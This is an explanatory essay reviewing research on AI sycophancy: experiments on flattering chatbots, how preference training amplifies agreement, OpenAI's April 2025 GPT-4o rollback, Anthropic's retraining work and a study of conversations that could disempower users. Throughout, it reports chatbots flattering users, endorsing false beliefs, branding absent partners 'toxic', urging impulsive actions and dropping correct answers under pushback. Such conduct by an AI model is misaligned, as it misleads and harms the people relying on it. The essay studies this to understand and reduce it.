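Calling an adviser sycophantic implies that a better adviser would have answered differently. In the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that flattering replies changed people's intentions but raises questions about method. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng points out that people also flatter each other, and that popular online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life.

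In their published response, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human standard fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their standard because people often expect an AI to be neutral. Paid online workers gave judgements similar to those of the strangers. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the AI more or less than strangers do.

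This is a good defence of the model study. A person who wants loyalty can ask a friend, but someone who consults a machine for an outside view has reason to complain if it always takes their side. The defence is weaker for the live chat. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous quarrels in which reasonable people could have supported either party, so nobody knows which participants were in the wrong. Some who felt vindicated by the flattering chatbot were probably right, and some whom the critical chatbot made more willing to apologise probably owed no apology. The live chat shows that a chatbot can shift how people judge their own behaviour, but it can't show that flattery made those judgements less accurate.

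The experiment also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. The messages in the scenario experiments are closer to real behaviour, but apologising to an imaginary sister-in-law has no real consequences. A half-point drop in willingness might disappear by the evening, or it might stop someone who was already hesitating from making a phone call.

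### Harm from flattery or benefit from challenge?

The comparison group is a bigger problem. The critical chatbot was told to find the user's behaviour unacceptable, so the difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and note that people often take neutral replies as implicit approval.

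*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer study, its users were more certain of their views than people who talked to a challenging chatbot, but not detectably more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. However, in a study of 391 people, those who used the flattering chatbot said it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did.

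Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, similarly found that chatbots that validated people's political views made those views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. They also tested chatbots with no special instructions, which had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. A good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found is therefore probably due to the criticism. The size of that part is unknown because the neutral comparisons did not measure willingness to apologise.

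Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of a chatbot's praise from those of its selection of facts. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, whereas validation made them enjoy the conversation. Flattery may therefore mislead people mainly by leaving things out. The live chats between participants and GPT-4o fit this explanation, because the flattering version suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

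### Decisions with a right answer

Questions with a correct answer avoid the argument over whose verdict counts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, begin with a mathematical argument that a flattering adviser can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence *d*₀ and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They pick an explanation *h*\* in proportion to those probabilities and tell the adviser about it. An honest adviser replies with a new example *d*₁ taken from the world as it is. A flattering adviser instead takes *d*₁ from the examples one would expect if *h*\* were true. If the person treats this example as independent evidence and updates correctly, then averaged over many such people

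E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

As a group, people who consult a flattering adviser get no closer to the truth, but each person who keeps seeing examples that fit their own explanation becomes surer of it. Their only mistake is to assume that the adviser picked its examples without regard to what they had told it, so this can happen even to people who aren't vain or prone to wishful thinking.

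Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their guess and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but could reject it after seeing 2-8-14. When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it chose the sequences itself, without instructions on how to choose, only 5.9% did, and people's confidence rose about as much as it did with chatbots told to be sycophantic. People whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically did no worse than those using the ordinary one, with 11.8% finding the rule, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

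Conlon and Schwardmann reach a much more optimistic conclusion from a larger experiment, which also had a group that decided without AI. They gave about 1,500 Americans decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and everyone made a final choice. The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's initial leaning.

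People with opposite leanings ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They would have ended up further apart if this slant had pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had chatted with the AI were also slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

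Sycophancy still had a downside. When the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared. People also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattery, but the alternative in their study was a chatbot that condemned the user, so the findings don't conflict. People may like some validation without wanting more than chatbots already give.

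Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people correct for the flattery they expect from a chatbot. Frequent AI users, who should know best what to expect, moved further from their initial leanings, which fits this explanation. But if people can correct for flattery, it is unclear why so few solved the number puzzle.

A likely reason is that the chatbots had different things to offer. A chatbot that can calculate a tax bill gives users information they didn't have, which can outweigh a slanted presentation. In the number puzzle, the chatbot could only contribute more examples, so choosing them poorly ruined its help. Personal quarrels are often more like the puzzle. When Dana asks whether her colleagues have turned against her, the assistant has only her account to go on. It can offer general knowledge about how people behave, including innocent reasons for leaving someone out of a lunch, but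 a flattering assistant is likely to omit those reasons. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, and none of their tasks involved a quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025 and used GPT-4o for the live chat, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and the study found no significant trend since 2024. This suggests the tendency has persisted, though a model can give one-sided advice about savings and still tell a user to apologise.

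### When validation is warranted

Some people who ask whether they did something wrong did nothing wrong, and a good adviser should tell them so. Someone who feels guilty about leaving a violent partner needs to hear that leaving was reasonable, and looking for the other side of the story would serve them badly. Validation becomes sycophancy only when it goes beyond what the facts or the person's interests warrant. A chatbot can also acknowledge that someone is hurt without endorsing what they did about it.

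Support also has value in itself. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' study of 391 people, those who talked to a flattering chatbot felt more understood and cared for than those who talked to a neutral one. When 500 other people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt best understood by it or found it easiest to talk to. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and put people off using them.

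A blunt chatbot would not solve the problem. The critical chatbot in the live chat was told to condemn the user regardless of the facts, so it was no more responsive to them than the flattering one. That makes it a poor model for the "tough love" that Cheng, in Stanford's 2026 account of the research, complained AI advice does not give people. Harshness may also be easy to dismiss, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and validating ones as unbiased.

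Criticism also doesn't need to be harsh to work. In the scenario about the pregnancy, one of the friendly replies told the man he had been in the wrong and ended with a heart. Friendly criticism affected people's judgement about as much as the formal version. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots could include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think the situation through before validating their view. A chatbot might ask Dana who arranged the lunch and whether anyone else was left out.

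## Why do models flatter users, and how far can training stop it?

A company can build a flattering chatbot without meaning to. If the people who compare answers during training slightly prefer agreeable ones, the preference model learns to score those answers higher, and training the chatbot on these scores can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to agree with users.

### How training magnifies a preference

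The preference model gives each answer a number, called its reward. Engineers usually fit the rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two answers have equal rewards, raters have a 50% chance of choosing A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead in reward grows. Suppose a user asks whether they were right to skip a sister's wedding. Answer A says yes, while answer B asks how the sister took it. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the formula gives A a lead of ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41.

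Engineers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and a number *b* sets its strength. In theory, the best result this training can reach is

final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(*r* ÷ *b*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If A and B were equally likely at the start, A ends up 1.5 to the power 1/*b* times as likely as B. When *b* is 1, the chatbot simply copies the raters' 60–40 split. When *b* is 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B (1.5¹⁰). The chatbot now takes the user's side more than 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the other answer.

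This example assumes that only two answers exist, that they start out equally likely, that the preference model has learned the raters' choices perfectly, that nothing else contributes to the reward and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The starting point matters a great deal, because if the original model would have given the agreeable answer once in a thousand times, the same training raises that only to about 5%. If 60% of raters instead prefer the frank answer, the chatbot becomes overwhelmingly frank.

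*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. When training pressure is weak, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, the average no longer reliably predicts whether agreement will increase, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can come to dominate even if most agreeing answers score badly.

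### Do raters reward agreement?

The mathematics doesn't show whether people prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account, and found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When users questioned its answers, for instance, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

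Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts.

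Using that preference model to select answers and train the chatbot had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong beliefs. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. Even the subject's founding study therefore gives little support to the idea that preference training always adds flattery.

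Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture with publicly available preference models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. As the theory predicts, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

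In the broadest study of human choices, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded 41,783 examples from three collections of ratings, and separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user had a valid point.

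In one exception relevant to personal advice, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two collections of ratings differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap. The contrast is still the best reason to think that companies could reduce flattery by collecting ratings differently, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a chatbot on each collection.

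Shapira and colleagues suggest having someone other than the person who asked the question rate the model's answers. They conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they share the misconceptions in the question. If so, this change would help reduce flattery.

### Flattery from other stages of training

Better ratings would not remove all deference, because some of it comes from learning to predict text. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw text predictor to the finished assistant. Even the raw predictors shifted their answers towards a claim placed before a question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from someone who admitted to being wrong about everything. This is unsurprising,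 since professors are right more often than such people in human writing.

Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. This includes versions whose further training consisted only of imitating example answers, without a preference model. When the user named an alternative, most of the models with further training also gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones. The models were small and the questions were multiple choice, so the findings may not carry over to the largest assistants or to a conversation about a marriage.

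Training for warmth is another cause. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. On tests of trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge, the warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

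The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Training three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, direct style left accuracy about the same or better, so extra training itself did not cause the damage. Most of the warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

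Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not make flattery more persuasive. This is compatible with the results of the warmth experiments, in which changing the models' style also changed their verdicts. It is less clear that warmth itself caused that change. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the rewriting instructions included validating the user's feelings, so the models may have learned to validate users' factual claims as well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they have not tested this.

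### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was a version of GPT-4o that it began releasing to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

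OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, in the formula's terms, the new signal added reward for agreeable answers while the signal that had offset their appeal lost influence.

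This account is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery.

The failure of the checks before release is better documented. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval, which had helped cause the problem in training, also helped hide it in testing. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

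### Anthropic's attempt to train flattery out

In an April 2026 study, Anthropic looked for sycophancy in Claude's answers to real requests for personal guidance. About 38,000 of the million conversations it sampled contained such requests. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Another Claude model graded whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

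By this measure Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some conversations Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and in others it helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced more sycophantic conversations than any other subject. Judging by its percentages, about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

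Anthropic also found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. This difference explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, which was 16 percentage points above the overall figure. If pushback had the same effect on every subject, the additional pushback would raise the rate by only about half a point. Anthropic names another cause that seems likely to matter more, which is that Claude hears only one side of the story. The grading may also exaggerate the effect of pushback, because a model can only fail to hold its ground if somebody challenges it.

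For the next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected ways users had pushed Claude into flattery, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and invented relationship problems based on them. A separate copy of Claude then graded pairs of Claude's responses against its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Human raters, who tend to prefer agreement, took no part in this step.

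Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the start of a conversation, including the flattering replies, as if the model had written them. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on other subjects.

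In one example from the test, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. When another user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, Sonnet 4.6 flattered them and Mythos Preview declined to guess.

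The comparison still can't show that the invented problems caused the improvement, because Anthropic changes many things between models and had no second Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without those problems. Opus 4.7 may have improved on other subjects because training on those problems generalised, or because an unrelated change made the whole model franker. The halved rate also comes from deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't measure how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use. And since Claude did the grading, any blind spot the grader shares with the models would go unnoticed.

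When an AI judge replaces human raters, its instructions can accidentally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values and, separately, on criteria for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first set of models and 36.9% in the second. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

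### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training does not use a judge. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a user's stated preference for a wrong answer and trained the model to respond as it had to the plain version. A second method trains the model to keep its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, close to those for the plain question when the user's opinion is added.

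The Google DeepMind researchers compared both methods with a form of preference training that rewarded the model's unswayed answer over its swayed one. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | Matching answers | Matching activations | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
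| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both consistency methods lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2.5 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. They helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less, which was the strongest model and had less room to improve. Preference training made that model considerably worse. Training it on good answers from an older, weaker model did too, and also cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

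Consistency training works only if the model answers well when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. Otherwise, the model learns to repeat its fault more consistently, which may explain the evidence cited in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) that the method can worsen bad behaviour a model already has. Personal advice is harder because the user's opinion is difficult to separate from the question. An engineer can delete "I like answer A" from a quiz question and leave the question intact. But when Dana asks whether the office has turned against her, her view of her colleagues shapes her whole account, and deleting it would leave almost nothing to answer.

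Engineers can also change a model's activations while it is answering. Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with those from the same question without the user's opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. The result shows that the user's opinion acts through those activations, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it needs a version of every question without the opinion.

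A more direct correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the wedding example, assuming the user was wrong to skip it, the deduction is ln(1.5). That cancels the raters' leaning and leaves the two answers as likely as each other, as they were before training, so it does not reduce any flattery the model started with. The method requires software that recognises agreement, including agreement implied by what an answer leaves out, and someone to decide when the user is wrong.

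### Instructions, profiles and the user's own wording

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot not to flatter. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise affect the answer. Most of the sycophancy remained, and some models became more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best but were still somewhat sycophantic. Other wordings may work better, but users who add such an instruction to their settings have little reason to assume it has worked.

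Giving a model a description of the user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models invented messages that invited undue agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A description that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. Companies whose chatbots remember users could therefore leave out the profile when a question calls for correction, although the chatbot would then lack details that help it tailor its advice.

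Users can try to reduce flattery by changing how they ask. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of dementia care, advises nurses to ask about the ethical considerations of a measure instead of saying they plan to adopt it and asking how to proceed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues that found more sycophancy when a claim was in the first person than in the third. A user could therefore describe their own quarrel as one between two strangers.

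Users' openness to disagreement also seems to help. The 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed most open to it. But this favours people who already suspect they may be wrong. A person who is certain that their husband is to blame is unlikely to rewrite the question neutrally before asking it.

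### When a model learns to disagree

Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how many answers a model changes under pressure, so a chatbot that never gave way would pass many of their tests. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer changes only when the user's claim shifts the model's preference by at least as much as the model initially favoured its own answer. Training can therefore lower the count by making the model more certain of everything, without making it better at judging what the user has said.

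Experiments have already shown this kind of overcorrection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with the user suggesting the right answer. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted 64.8–79.6%, depending on the model, and still resisted false suggestions well.

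Training examples can also be balanced more carefully. In an experiment described in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), each question appeared once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, so a model would gain nothing by always disagreeing. But balance may not be enough. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that when models yielded less to unsupported pressure, they often also became less likely to change an answer in response to real evidence, even when training targeted both behaviours. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models, and attempts to separate them brought modest gains that varied by model.

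In personal advice, overcorrecting for flattery would harm people whose complaints are justified. Someone who describes a controlling partner may be worse off receiving reflexive doubt than reflexive sympathy.

### Results for newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement only when the user's claim did not deserve it, to try to avoid rewarding stubbornness. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.9%, with some Claude models close to zero. Companies can evidently build models that rarely fail this kind of test.

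A low sycophancy score on single messages may not carry over to long conversations. In the same year, Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of the real conversations about relationships that Anthropic examined. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different graders and definitions and may have tested different versions of Claude. But each test message contained one claim that the researchers had already judged, while a person describing a marriage may supply pages of detail that nobody can check.

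Correcting a false statement is also a different skill from giving balanced advice, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant progress on balanced advice since 2024. A model could tell a user that their legal claim against an employer is mistaken, then give only reasons to resign in the rest of its answer.

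## When does an AI become the judge of what is real and right?

A user who hears only reasons to resign can still disagree with them, but a chatbot has much more power over someone who lets it decide what is happening, who is to blame and what to do next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them data that outsiders rarely see but also meant that the company was studying its own product.

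### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. If Dana's assistant convinces her that the whole office has turned against her when it hasn't, it has distorted her beliefs. If it calls her colleague toxic and she adopts this verdict, although she has always believed in giving people another chance, it has distorted her value judgement. If it writes an angry message that doesn't express what she wanted to say, and she sends it unchanged, it has distorted her action.

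Transcripts rarely show what someone values, or what they did after closing the chat. The researchers therefore rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. They point out that a doctor's appointment also has this potential, because the doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. A good doctor uses that power in the patient's interest. A high rating means a conversation could have disempowered the user, but doesn't show that it did.

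The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, including authority projection, that they expected to make disempowerment more likely. The table gives the rates of severe ratings reported in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the researchers rated | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Potential distortion of beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
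| Potential distortion of value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential distortion of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
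| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a ruler or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations a day, and about 300,000 involving severely vulnerable users. These are counts of conversations, and one person may account for many of them.

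Most of the risk was in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

### How reliable are the ratings?

To protect privacy, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as ordinary coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. To check Opus 4.5, a person rated 50 other conversations, which users had shared as feedback, on all seven measures. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, and a grader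 that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe".

The rarity of severe cases creates a bigger problem. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%, and a check of 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. The screening step probably also missed some cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings marked as moderate or severe on some measure. Sharma and colleagues say their results offer a broad picture, not precise estimates.

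The ratings for authority projection show how such errors arise. In the most common pattern among the 539 conversations in this analysis, users treated Claude as a mentor or expert. Others called it "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions and described themselves as its servants. But in the second most common pattern, users made Claude call them "Master". The rating system had picked up submissive language regardless of whether the user or Claude was the one submitting.

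*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why people treat a program as a friend or trusted expert. Until recently, coherent and responsive language came only from other people, so readers perceive a mind behind it even when they know they are using a computer. The researchers call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It may explain why someone would thank a chatbot or confide in it, but it explains less well why a few people submit to its authority, since all users encounter the same fluent language.

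Conversations with stronger amplifying factors had more potential for distortion. Where that potential was at least moderate, users who projected authority onto Claude or were attached to it were especially likely to show signs of having acted on what it told them. We would expect this if authority projection weakens people's judgement. However, the same model made both ratings from the same transcript, so one alarming phrase could have raised both.

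### Verdicts on absent partners, and messages people regretted

Software grouped similar conversations and described each group, using illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words. In one group, users spent from 15 to more than 200 exchanges asking Claude whether their partners loved them, or whether something a partner had done was manipulation. Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Across the whole sample, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. Claude had no way of knowing what those people felt, because it had heard only the user's side.

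In another group, Claude wrote people's romantic messages for them, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. It specified which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. Users pasted in the replies they received and asked what to say next.

In about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs of regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. Signs that users had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, appeared in 0.048%. Most of those users expressed no regret, which is unsurprising because people who recognise a belief as false have usually stopped holding it. Both rates may be too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell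 the chatbot. The researchers also had only a handful of clear examples to check these ratings against.

### Why approval gives little warning

Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of all marks were positive, and the share was higher where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. It fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its chatbot on these marks would therefore get no warning from users it had misled into false beliefs.

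The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to invent 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the sets grew. Selecting replies this way did not increase disempowerment, as selecting by users' thumbs-up ratings might have, but it did not reliably reduce it either.

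One of the researchers' examples makes this result look less troubling. An overwhelmed user has a report due at five. It is already one o'clock, they haven't eaten, and they want Claude to decide what they should do. One reply orders them to stop work and eat something. The other also recommends eating, but adds that they know their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the order higher, while the researchers' grader classed it as disempowering. Many hungry and exhausted people would prefer the order too. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best".

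On this definition, deference is disempowering only when it leaves people with false beliefs, values that aren't theirs or actions they wouldn't endorse. Children who defer to their parents, and adults who choose to give another person authority over them, are therefore not necessarily disempowered. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but the loss doesn't matter on this definition if satellite navigation takes them where they want to go. This is close to Raz's test for legitimate authority, which also depends on whether people act better on their own reasons when they defer.

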